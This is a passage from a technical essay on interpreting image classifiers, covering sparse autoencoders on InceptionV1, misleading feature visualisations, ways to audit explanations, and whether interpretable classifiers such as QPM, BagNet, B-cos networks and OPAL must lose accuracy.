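Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a pattern across the layer's units, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. The autoencoder has more patterns than the layer has units, and its training penalises both errors in rebuilding *x* and the total of the *f* values. It could rebuild the diagonal curve from the "up" and "right" patterns, with a total of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. A separate diagonal pattern reduces the total to 1, which lowers the penalty. Only a few of the resulting features are active at any one place in a picture.

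Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. Some features matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations that no unit covered. She confirmed this with the same kind of drawn curves the OpenAI team had used.

Gorton also split up some confusing units. One that Olah's team could not classify separated into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and certain textures. A unit for boundaries with fur on one side separated into a general boundary detector and a fur detector. A unit for curves in two orientations separated into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. When she increased the penalty, this third feature became weaker and the other two stronger.

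Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and the result supports her. But it also means the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. The diagonal example raises a similar doubt, because the penalty favours a separate pattern for any common orientation, whether or not later layers treat it as a separate feature. To show that the network uses the new curve detectors, researchers would have to change them and check whether circle and spiral detectors respond as expected.

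Gorton calls the work a very early report and says it offers examples, not a systematic case. She doesn't measure how accurate InceptionV1 remains when the rebuilt activity replaces the original. In mixed3b, she first trained an autoencoder only on the group of units with 5 × 5 filters, because she expected features to stay within one group. When she later included the whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in that group, so the first autoencoder had missed parts of the features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and concludes that understanding the network on a larger scale needs more research, for example with automated descriptions of features.

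### Feature visualisations that mislead

Much of this evidence relies on feature visualisation, in which a program creates an image to increase a unit's response. Olah and colleagues argue that this shows what causes the unit to respond, since the program adds everything in the image for that purpose. That is true of the artificial image, but the unit might respond to photographs for different reasons.

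Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* that a unit's feature visualisation can be very different from what the unit responds to in natural pictures. They added circuits to a network that process visualisations and natural pictures differently. One kind of circuit leaves the unit's behaviour on photographs unchanged but switches to a different signal when the input looks like an image being optimised for a visualisation. This lets the researchers choose what the visualisation shows while hardly changing the network's answers to ordinary photographs.

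Nobody suspects that InceptionV1 contains such a switch. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmodified networks process feature visualisations very differently from photographs, which casts doubt on whether the visualisations explain how these networks classify photographs. They also proved that, without further assumptions about a network, feature visualisation can reliably show what the network computes only in very limited cases.

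The case for curve detectors remains fairly strong despite this, because the drawn curves, the rotated pictures and the weights are independent evidence. Descriptions based on a visualisation and a few example pictures are much more common and less secure. Human tests support this, since people predicted units' responses better from photographs than from feature visualisations. Cammarata and colleagues used feature visualisation to find faint curves in "unrelated" pictures, so that finding also needs another check.

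### Auditing a claim that a network has been explained

A claim to have explained a large network should come with answers to four questions.

1. **What share of the units does the explanation describe?** Draw 100 units at random, write down what each responds to, and have someone else use the descriptions to predict responses to new pictures. If 70 descriptions pass, the share for the whole network is probably between 61% and 79%.
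2. **How much behaviour remains when only the described parts are kept?** Replace the activity of all other parts with their activity on other pictures, and measure how often the answers stay the same, corrected for guessing.
3. **Which errors does the explanation predict?** List pictures that the network should get wrong, and compare its error rate on these with its error rate on similar pictures.
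4. **Does the explanation work for new classes?** Fix the method first, then draw the classes at random.

The share of InceptionV1 that has been described is known only roughly. Olah's team sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers, about 11% of the network's units, into families. They gave some of these units only a few minutes' attention, and they regard some families as categories of convenience. The ten curve units they studied in depth are 0.1% of the network's units. Nobody seems to have published how much of the network's behaviour remains when only the described units are kept. If only the ten curve units were kept in mixed3b, accuracy would presumably collapse, because the later layers also use information about colour and texture.

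Explanations have predicted some individual errors, such as the failure on right-facing animals. Another example comes from CLIP, in which researchers at OpenAI found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggested that a written label could fool the network, and CLIP did classify an apple with a note saying "iPod" on it as an iPod. These examples don't show what share of a network's ordinary errors an explanation can predict. The researchers also could not find a unit or simple combination of units for San Francisco, although CLIP can often identify photographs taken there.

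In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to explain errors more systematically. They sort a network's internal activity into 32 recurring patterns and use Grad-CAM maps from different stages of training to estimate which patterns raise the score for which class. Some patterns counted towards a 7 at one stage and towards a 2 at another. The researchers altered pictures with such patterns and trained the network further, which removed about 5 confusions between the most confused classes on MNIST and 23 on CIFAR-10. They didn't test the method on ImageNet. Fewer confusions after extra training also don't show that the explanation had predicted the original ones.

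Researchers have used pruning to measure how much of a network is needed to recognize one class. A program removes connections and keeps those that matter for that class, which form a circuit. Andrade (2025) extracted a circuit for each of a set of ImageNet categories and tested it on 30 new pictures per category. The circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, which is 90.9% of the full network's 52.3%. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score.

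But nobody has described what these circuits compute. A program found them, and a person who looked at the remaining connections might understand no more than before. The scores also don't show that a circuit behaves like the network. In *Dissecting sparse circuits*, the score often rose at first as the program removed connections, to a median peak of 188% of the full network's score. A circuit that scores nearly twice as high as the network must be giving different answers, so agreement with the network's answers would be a better measure than accuracy. The paper suggests that the full network has pathways that inhibit each other. If so, pruning removes part of the mechanism that a complete explanation would have to cover.

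Vision transformers have been studied less in this way. Nanda still lists as an open question which methods used on InceptionV1 and language models also work on them. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on several vision transformers. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Some of the features that a classifier on top of DINOv2 uses respond everywhere in a picture except on the object being classified. A saliency map that marked only the object would miss these features.

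After listing 32,000 features, researchers still have to describe each one and test the description. Going through two features took 25 minutes in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. At that rate, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to go through all of them once. Researchers can also replace a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the accuracy, but this tests whether the features carry the right information, not whether their descriptions are correct.

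In the table, "no figure" means that none seems to have been published for an ImageNet classifier.

| Question | InceptionV1 | Pruned circuits | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units described | 11% sorted into families, 0.1% studied in depth | None | No figure |
| Behaviour kept by described parts | No figure | 90.9% of accuracy, but the parts have no description | No figure |
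| Errors predicted | Individual cases | No figure | No figure |
| Success on randomly drawn new classes | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Casper's digit network has an explanation that can be scored by how often its answers match the network's, but no ImageNet network has one.

### Whether complete reverse engineering is possible

Olah and colleagues hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole network into statements about circuits, each small enough to check. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the ten curve detectors and spent months. If that meant three months, 10,000 units at the same rate would take 250 years. Cammarata and colleagues reply that they understood the basics at first glance and spent most of the time on details and new methods. Families of units also save work, because someone who understands one curve detector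 largely understands its rotated copies. This reply is fair if basic descriptions are enough, but the audit requires descriptions that predict the network's behaviour, and it is unclear how many descriptions made at a glance would pass.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal in late 2025. He argued that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful, and pointed to his own work with colleagues on transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. When they pruned these models for narrow tasks, the remaining circuits were small enough for people to follow. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute. These are also language models trained to be sparse, so even if Gao is right about them, the result doesn't explain an existing image network.

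Nanda once hoped for an almost full understanding but has become more sceptical. In late 2025 he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended choosing concrete problems and judging interpretability by whether it helps solve them. On this view, explaining part of a network can be enough. A botanist who learns that her classifier relies on lawns can collect better training pictures without knowing what the other 9,000 units do.

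*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion between AI safety researchers about language models, shows why the two sides disagree about partial explanations. One participant argues that explaining 50% or even 90% of a model's performance may cover only what much weaker models can also do, and sets the standard for large models at about 99%. Another replies that a model may consist of many overlapping rules of thumb, which would make 99% unrealistic, and that the test itself may disturb the model and cause some of the missing performance.

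The first argument also applies to images. Suppose an explanation preserves 75% of the accuracy of a network that scores 70%. The explained part scores 52.5%, about the same as the whole network that Andrade studied. Everything that makes the 70% network better than Andrade's could be in the unexplained part. This may not matter for the botanist's lawn problem, but it matters to someone who wants to rule out *any* hidden flaw.

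Critics question the basic approach of this research. Casper also objects that researchers too often present appealing examples as results. He wants them to show that their tools help engineers with realistic problems, such as finding planted triggers. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further, arguing that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or an ant colony, whose behaviour can't be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for people to follow. They recommend starting with patterns of activity across the whole network and studying how these relate to its behaviour.

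The gaps in the table support Casper's complaint better than Hendrycks and Hiscott's. Nobody has come close to explaining an ImageNet network, but Nanda notes that very few researchers worked on image circuits, and most of the field has since moved to language models. The small share of units described is therefore weak evidence that the rest can't be described. The polysemantic units are a more serious problem, which sparse autoencoders have so far solved only for selected examples.

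Researchers on different sides agree about much of what is missing. Nanda and Casper both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which covers how to divide a network into parts, describe what each part does and check the descriptions. For InceptionV1, checking could begin with the curve detectors, because the artificial units already exist and the only missing step is to measure the network's accuracy with and without them.

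## Whether theory requires accuracy and interpretability to conflict

Nobody has explained an existing ImageNet network well enough to pass an audit, so a developer who needs an understandable classifier may prefer to train one that is interpretable by design. Many researchers expect such a classifier to be less accurate, and call this the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They use the name for three different claims:

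1. The best interpretable classifier that could exist makes more errors than the best classifier of any kind.
2. The interpretable classifiers that people can actually find, with the data and time they have, make more errors than the other classifiers they can find.
3. Among the classifiers that already exist, the more accurate ones are harder to explain.

Only mathematics can support claim 1, because nobody can train every possible classifier, but one interpretable classifier with near-perfect accuracy on a task would refute the claim for that task. Testing claim 2 requires training interpretable and uninterpretable classifiers on the same pictures, and testing claim 3 requires comparing explanations of trained networks that differ in accuracy. Claim 2 may be true even where claim 1 is false, for example if a short, perfect rule for recognising daisies exists but nobody has found it.

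In *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability conflict when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and the size of the conflict is the accuracy lost by insisting on an interpretable one. If the best network scores 92% and the best interpretable classifier 88%, the loss is 4 points. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, add that a genuine trade-off must also involve a hard choice, in which each option is better in some way that matters. A botanist who only wants to discard obvious non-daisies may not care about 4 points, in which case she can use the interpretable classifier without losing anything she needs.

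### The case for a conflict

Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped develop decision trees and random forests, argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires more complex methods. A person can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, usually predicts better but has no single path to follow. This argument rests on experience with particular methods, so it supports claim 2 more than claim 1.

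DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, popularised the idea that accuracy and interpretability conflict with a chart from its programme on explainable AI. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, reproduce it as an example of how people picture the conflict. The chart places deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the opposite end. It is a sketch rather than a plot of measurements, with no units on either axis and no stated task, data set or test of explainability.

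There is also a mathematical argument. Let *H* be all the classifiers a developer considers, *H_I* the interpretable ones among them, and *R(h)* the error rate of classifier *h* on new pictures. Then

lowest *R(h)* in *H* ≤ lowest *R(h)* in *H_I*

because every member of *H_I* also belongs to *H*. The best interpretable classifier therefore can't beat the best classifier overall. But it can equal it, and the inequality holds for any restriction at all. It would hold if the developer considered only networks whose first weight is positive, and nobody would expect that to cost accuracy. So the argument establishes only that interpretability can't lower the best attainable error.

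*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) gives a reason to expect interpretable models to lose accuracy. Linear classifiers, rule lists and small trees are readable because they can express only a few kinds of function, so they can't learn complicated relations. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function. How much this matters depends on how complicated the task is and what the inputs are.

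### How a restriction can reduce errors

Training has only a limited number of pictures, so it doesn't find the best classifier in a family. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a classifier's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the family. The estimation error is the additional error that arises because the training pictures don't identify that classifier. Restricting the family can raise the approximation error but not lower it. It often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller family contains fewer classifiers that fit the training pictures by chance.

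This invented example compares a large family of networks with a small family of readable ones. Each cell gives approximation error plus estimation error.

| Training pictures | All networks | Readable networks only |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4% + 14% = 18% | 9% + 4% = 13% |
| 800 | 4% + 7% = 11% | 9% + 2% = 11% |
| 20,000 | 4% + 1.4% = 5.4% | 9% + 0.4% = 9.4% |

The estimation error halves whenever the number of pictures quadruples, which is the rate in the standard worst-case bound. Claim 1 is true throughout the table, since 9% is more than 4%. Claim 2 is false with 200 pictures, because the readable network is better by 5 points, but with 20,000 pictures the readable network is worse by 4 points.

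This fits the scar classifier described earlier, whose short, readable measurements beat deep networks when there were few training pictures. The benefit should be much smaller on ImageNet, which has well over a million training pictures. Large networks also tend to overfit less than worst-case bounds suggest. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) cites theoretical work on networks that do well on new data despite having more parameters than training examples.

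Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a case in which the readable classifier is just as accurate but too hard to find. Suppose the inputs are yes-or-no features and the true rule for "daisy" has three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "white petals and yellow disc". Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient program can learn every such rule in this short form. But an efficient program can learn an equivalent rule written as a long list of conditions, all of which must hold, each of the form "*a* or *b* or *c*". With 20 features and their opposites, there are 40³ = 64,000 conditions to consider.

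The short and long versions give identical answers, so claim 1 is false here. Claim 2 may still be true when computing time is limited. The proof concerns the hardest rules of this form, but the rules for real flowers could be easier to find.

These results mean that theory neither requires accuracy and interpretability to conflict for every task nor rules out a conflict. Only measurement can settle claim 2 for a particular set of images.

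### The Rashomon argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Crook and colleagues summarise her as saying that interpretable models can match black boxes in most real applications, and that a well-built one could use any pattern a black box uses.

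Her general argument rests on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. (It was Breiman who coined the term "Rashomon effect", for data that many different models describe about equally well.) Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as all models *f* in a family for which

*L(f)* ≤ *L(best)* + *θ*

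*L* is the loss on the training data, such as the error rate, and *θ* is a margin the researcher chooses. If the best decision tree gets 10% of cases wrong and *θ* is 1 percentage point, the set contains every tree that gets at most 11% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

The argument is that a large set probably contains some simple models. Suppose 1,000 models in a family of a million are short enough to read, and that these are as likely to be accurate as any others. With a Rashomon ratio of 1%, the set has 10,000 members, and about 10 of them are readable. With a ratio of 0.001%, the set has only 10 members, and most likely none of them is readable.

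A Rashomon set could be enormous and still contain no readable models if every readable model misses something essential. Crook and colleagues object that Rudin has not shown either that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that simple models exist in the set under certain assumptions, but those assumptions concern how well a simpler family of models can approximate a larger one, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

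The empirical evidence is better. Semenova, Rudin and Parr examined 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, the error fell at first as the family of models grew, then levelled off while the Rashomon ratio began to shrink, so further complexity barely improved accuracy. They also found that simple, accurate models tended to exist where many different learning methods scored about the same. Developers can therefore check whether such a model is likely to exist by running a few standard methods, which is much easier than searching for the best readable model.

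Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer an explanation for the large sets. Whether somebody will commit a crime within two years depends partly on chance, so the labels in such data are noisy. Noise makes complex models do worse on new cases than on the training data. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler family of models. A larger share of the models in that family is close to the best. The researchers demonstrate this last step on 19 data sets and prove it for decision trees under some assumptions.

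Even if we can prove that a simple model exists, we may not be able to find it. Crook and colleagues note that finding an optimal decision tree is computationally intractable in general. They propose adding development time to the trade-off as a third quantity. With more time, a team may improve both accuracy and interpretability, but with a fixed amount of time it may have to choose between them. They also complain that Rudin allows plenty of time for building interpretable models without asking how well the same effort could explain a black box. The complaint is fair, but the work on curve detectors took months, which suggests that the same effort might explain only a little of a black box.

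### Whether people understand simple models better

Both sides usually assume that people find small trees and linear models easier to understand than neural networks or random forests. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this on two tasks with tabular data, predicting which Portuguese students were at risk of failing and estimating house prices in a county in Washington state. Participants saw the profile of a student or a house, predicted the output of one of four types of model (two interpretable and two black-box), and picked the feature that mattered most.

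Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of model. If anything, participants did best with the black boxes, partly because those who saw a decision tree often named the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was. More information also confused some participants.

With 160 observations per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is around 10 points, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either kind of model. The black boxes did better only on a measure specific to the task, not on general measures of accuracy. The study therefore provides little evidence about cases in which a black box is much more accurate. But it does weaken the case for calling a model interpretable because of its type, without testing whether people understand it.

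### From tables to pixels

Sparse rules, which use only a few inputs, help readers only if those inputs are already meaningful. In a table of borrowers, each column means something, such as income or age, so a rule that uses three columns is short and readable. In a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of individual pixels. A rule such as "if pixel (112, 87) is brighter than 140, answer daisy" is just as short, but a reader learns nothing about daisies from it, and it fails as soon as the flower moves slightly.

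Crook and colleagues see the history of image recognition as evidence that this gap is hard to close by hand. For decades, researchers designed features themselves or derived simple ones with general-purpose algorithms, but neither approach performed well enough on complex images. Deep networks succeeded by learning their own features. People recognise a daisy easily but struggle to explain how in terms of pixels, and there may be too many useful features to write down by hand. This history is strong evidence that claim 2 was true when deep learning took over. It is weaker evidence for claim 1, because decades of failure don't prove that no readable program exists, and language models can now write and test far more code than those researchers could.

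Raw photographs also fail the check that Semenova, Rudin and Parr recommend, which is whether different methods score about the same. Linear models and decision trees applied directly to ImageNet's pixels are much less accurate than convolutional networks. ImageNet also seems to have less label noise than many data sets. Russakovsky and colleagues found that only 0.3% of the labels they checked were wrong, whereas Semenova and colleagues cite estimates of 8% to 38.5% for real-world data sets. If noise is the main reason why simple models do well on tabular data, they have less of an advantage on ImageNet. This is an inference from results on tabular data, and some photographs are ambiguous in ways other than mislabeling, like the one of a strawberry next to an apple.

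The Rashomon argument may still apply to the last step of an image classifier. Once a network has turned the pixels into scores for petals, discs and leaves, those scores are named variables, and a small decision tree might combine them as accurately as a more complex model. ProtoPNet, by Rudin and her colleagues, similarly restricts how the classifier combines matches with its prototypes, but it leaves a deep network to compute the features. That network is still unexplained, and the tests on cartoon birds showed how often a match between two regions misleads a viewer. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect that the final step can be simple with little loss of accuracy, but almost no reason to expect that the computation of concepts from pixels can be interpretable.

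### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make the boldest recent claim against a conflict. They call the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and describe a design that is supposed to avoid it. Their definition of interpretability assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to think. For this user, a model has to meet three requirements:

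- Its score for a concept rises whenever the user would say that the concept applies more strongly.
- Its output stays the same if the input changes in a way that affects none of the concepts. Replacing the lawn behind a daisy, for example, should make no difference unless "lawn" is a concept.
- It combines the concepts in a way that the user can follow, such as a weighted sum.

Barbiero and colleagues accept that these requirements can cost accuracy. The concepts can't contain more information about the correct label than the original input does, and usually contain less. To recover what is missing, they add a second component, the residual, which has access to the whole input:

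output = weighted sum of concepts + residual

They train the weighted sum by itself, so that the residual can't change it, and train the residual to correct the sum's errors.

However, the complete model no longer meets the second requirement. Suppose the concepts give a photograph a score of 1 for "daisy" and 2 for "bee", and the residual adds 3 to "daisy" because of the lawn, so the answer is "daisy". If someone replaces the lawn with gravel and the residual drops to 0, the answer becomes "bee", although no concept has changed. Barbiero and colleagues still count their design as meeting the requirement, apparently because a user can switch off the residual and get back the weighted sum unchanged. But switching it off also removes the accuracy it added.

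Their own experiment shows how large this loss can be. They trained small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. A concept-only model had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. Adding the residual closed most of this gap, but switching it off brought perplexity back to about the level of the concept-only model, so the system could be accurate or interpretable but not both in the same prediction.

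One advantage of the design is that changing a concept by hand affected the output about twice as much as in a similar model with an unconstrained residual, and the effect was the same with the residual on or off. This may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model through its concepts, but not for someone who wants to know why it answered "daisy".

The third requirement is also weaker than it looks. A weighted sum meets it because of its form, even though this one has over 1.2 million weights, connecting 623 concepts to a vocabulary of 2,000 words and word parts. Barbiero and colleagues argue that formal properties like these don't need a user study. They are right about linearity, but finding out whether anyone can follow the sum does require a user study.

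They tested the first requirement on images but didn't measure how the design affects an image classifier's accuracy. They made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and used three vision-language models, including CLIP, to rank them. The models disagreed in most cases and often got the order wrong. For one of them, comparing each picture with examples already sorted by redness gave a perfect ranking without retraining. However, redness is an easier concept to rank than "petal", which has no equally obvious scale.

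A developer who claims to have avoided the trade-off in this way should report accuracy with and without the residual. If a classifier scores 91% with it and 70% without it, the residual changes the answer for at least 21% of pictures, and the concepts alone don't explain those answers.

Schwartz and colleagues make the division explicit for each picture. Their decision trees classify the cases they can handle and pass the rest to a black box. The tree itself determines which cases to pass on, so a user can follow that step too. On the CUB bird photographs, a tree with at most eight successive questions about yes-or-no concepts matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck that combines its concepts with a 60,000-parameter network. The tree classified 57% of the pictures itself. For the other 43%, the user gets a label from the black box without an explanation, but knows that the explanation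 is missing.

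## Measuring the accuracy cost of interpretable image classifiers

Researchers have to measure how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing an interpretable classifier, because theory doesn't determine it. They usually train an interpretable classifier and an ordinary one and compare their top-1 accuracy. In recent papers, the interpretable one is often only about a percentage point less accurate, and sometimes it is more accurate. These results are less impressive than they seem, partly because the comparisons tend to favour the interpretable classifier and partly because few researchers test whether people understand it.

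### What a fair comparison needs

Ideally, the two classifiers differ only in the restriction that makes one of them interpretable. They should have the same backbone (the deep network that turns pixels into features) and the same training pictures at the same resolution. Scores from different papers can't replace such a pair. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 identifies 86.6% of the CUB test birds. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.6% for the same kind of network with different training settings. This 14-point difference between two ordinary networks is larger than most of the losses that researchers attribute to interpretability.

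The researcher should put equal effort into finding good training settings for each classifier, rather than use identical settings for both, because a learning rate that suits one may be poor for the other. If the interpretable classifier gets a second round of training, or any other technique that raises accuracy without restricting the classifier, the ordinary one should get it too.

Finally, someone has to test whether people understand the same version of the interpretable classifier whose accuracy the paper reports. Otherwise a developer could report the accuracy of a large version alongside a user study of a small one.

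### A task where average colour is enough

On an easy task, a very simple classifier may be good enough. Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2023), in *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead*, sorted crates of bananas into four stages of ripeness for a wholesale market in Treviso. They used 927 photographs taken under fairly constant lighting. A program removes the background, evens out the brightness and reduces each photograph to its average red, green and blue values. A decision tree then compares these three values with thresholds.

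| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three people from the market | 75.0% |
| Small convolutional network | 93.5% |
| Decision tree on average colour | 97.2% |
| MobileNetV2, a pretrained convolutional network | 97.4% |
| Pretrained vision transformer | 99.7% |

The tree beats the small network, which fits the theoretical point that restrictions can help when there are few training pictures. Against the best network, it makes between eight and nine times as many errors (284 in 10,000 crates, compared with 33), though Rizzo and colleagues call the loss minimal. Their classifiers only confused neighbouring stages, so these errors may well do little harm.

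The researchers also asked 20 people with a stake in the task which explanation was most informative. Seven chose a plot of the colours the tree assigns to each stage, and three found no explanation useful. The other ten chose heat maps of the transformer, although the researchers thought the marked regions looked random. The survey recorded preferences and didn't test whether anyone could predict the tree's answers. 70% said they would give up about 5% of accuracy for a more transparent classifier, which is more than they would lose by using the tree.

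The method works because ripeness depends mostly on colour. It would not detect a daisy on a lawn, because the average colour of the image is green with or without the daisy.

### A few features per class

Most interpretable classifiers for harder tasks keep a deep backbone and restrict how its features are turned into class scores. An ordinary ResNet-50 computes each class score as a weighted sum of 2,048 features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) shorten this sum by fitting a new last layer to the same features, with a penalty that makes most of the weights exactly zero. The daisy score might then be 2.1 times feature 17, plus 1.4 times feature 302, plus three more terms. They also had people predict the model's outputs, look for misleading cues and examine misclassifications.

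Norrenbrock and colleagues report that this method, with about five features per class, lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 58.0%. This is probably because the network learned its features for use in sums of all 2,048, so no five of them contain enough information about a class.

The solution is to train the features again after shortening the sums. One earlier classifier, the SLDD-Model, chooses its features with the method of Wong and colleagues, then continues training without changing which features it uses. It gets 72.7% accuracy on ImageNet using only 50 features in total.

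QPM, a later classifier by some of the same researchers, makes the sums even simpler. A program picks 50 of the 2,048 features and assigns exactly five to each class, each with a weight of 1. It is designed to pick features that respond strongly to their classes and differ from one another. Training then continues with this assignment fixed. The daisy score is the sum of five features, and a reader can compare two classes by comparing their lists of features. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features out of 50, more than enough to give each of the 1,000 classes a different set. QPM gets 74.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

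CHiQPM improves on this with 75.3%, 0.8 points below the ordinary network. It sets negative feature values to zero, so a feature can only count in favour of a class. On birds and cars, it also makes many pairs of similar classes share four of their five features. In an example with three features per class, the bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird differ only in a feature that responds to a red eye. If the eye is hard to see, CHiQPM can return a group of black birds instead of a single species. For instance, it can return every species that has the same three strongest features as its top prediction. On CUB, these groups contain 2.1 species on average and include the correct one 91.6% of the time.

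The loss of 0.8 points is probably an underestimate. Norrenbrock and colleagues used the ordinary ImageNet network without training it further, but they trained CHiQPM for another 70 epochs (passes through the training pictures), which took about 105 hours. Some of that extra training might have improved the ordinary network too.

CHiQPM also has a drawback that top-1 accuracy doesn't measure. On CUB, its own method needs lists of 9.1 species on average to include the right one 95% of the time. A standard statistical method applied to the same network's scores needs only 2.4. At 88%, both methods average about 1.2 species. However, CHiQPM's lists are easier to explain and contain species that are more alike.

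Norrenbrock and colleagues ran no user study, so it isn't known whether people understand the 50 features. With 1,000 classes and five features per class, each of the 50 features is used by 100 classes on average, and a good description of it has to fit all of them. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may respond to several unrelated things, and that on ImageNet the heat maps don't always seem to mark what a feature responds to. A user study would be feasible, since one person working at the pace of the earlier study of sparse autoencoder features could get through all 50 in about ten hours.

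### Separate patches and one linear map per picture

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge's BagNet (2019) limits its backbone to one small patch of the image at a time. It scores each patch for every class and averages the scores, so a heat map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Rearranging the patches would leave the average unchanged, so BagNet can't detect whether a yellow disc lies inside a ring of petals unless both fit into one patch.

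With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, BagNet gets 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 93% for ResNet-50. The loss is surprisingly small, given that BagNet doesn't use information about how the parts of an object fit together. This suggests that ImageNet can be a poor test of whether a classifier recognises whole objects.

B-cos networks, introduced by Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele in 2022, restrict the units instead. An ordinary unit with weights *w* computes the weighted sum *w* · *x* of its input *x*. If *w* has length 1, a B-cos unit computes

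output = |cos(*x*, *w*)|^(*B* − 1) × (*w* · *x*)

Here cos(*x*, *w*) is 1 if the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose *B* is 2 and the input is (3, 4). A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input and outputs 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) would normally output 3, but its cosine is 0.6, so it outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

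For this input, the second unit acts like an ordinary unit with weights (0.6, 0). Every layer can be rewritten this way as a table of fixed weights, and multiplying the tables gives one table for the whole network. The daisy score is then exactly a weighted sum of the pixel values. Because poorly aligned units produce weak outputs, training pushes the weights to line up with the patterns that matter for a class, so a picture of the weights tends to show recognisable parts of the object. Böhle and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks with the same architecture.

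A B-cos network's weighted sum exactly summarizes how the network scored one picture. If someone replaces the lawn with gravel, the network computes new weights, and the old ones don't show what the new score will be. People may therefore still be unable to predict the network's answer to the next photograph.

### Prototypes and the OPAL results

Carretero and colleagues found that ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype classifier, scored lower than an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny on all five datasets. The gap ranged from 1.7 points (cars) to 10.1 points (pets). They took some of the prototype classifiers' scores from earlier publications, so the models compared may not always share a backbone.

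Their own classifier, OPAL, replaces stored prototypes with five "slots" for each class:

1. The backbone divides the picture into a grid of positions and scores every slot at every position.
2. At each position, a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, so the slots compete for that position.
3. For each slot, OPAL keeps the highest share found anywhere in the picture.
4. It scales the resulting list of numbers to length 1 and compares it with a fixed target for each class. The target has equal values in the class's own slots and zeros elsewhere. The closest target determines the answer.

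Suppose there are two classes, daisy and bee, with two slots each. The highest shares are 0.8 and 0.6 for the daisy slots and 0.1 and 0.2 for the bee slots. After scaling, the similarity is 0.97 to the daisy target and 0.21 to the bee target. Similarity to a class's target is higher when the evidence is spread across all of that class's slots. With five slots per class, evidence spread evenly gives a similarity of up to 1, while the same amount in a single slot gives at most 0.45.

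OPAL explains an answer by marking the position where each of the five slots had its highest share. Carretero and colleagues call the marked patch the exact evidence for that slot's contribution. This is an overstatement, because in a deep backbone the features at one position also depend on the surrounding parts of the image. BagNet avoids this problem by excluding the surroundings from each feature.

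At first sight, OPAL looks more accurate than ordinary networks. Carretero and colleagues compared them in 45 cases, using nine backbones on each of five image collections (birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers). OPAL scored higher in 37 cases, tied in 2 and scored lower in 6, by at most one point. The average gain was 2.9 points.

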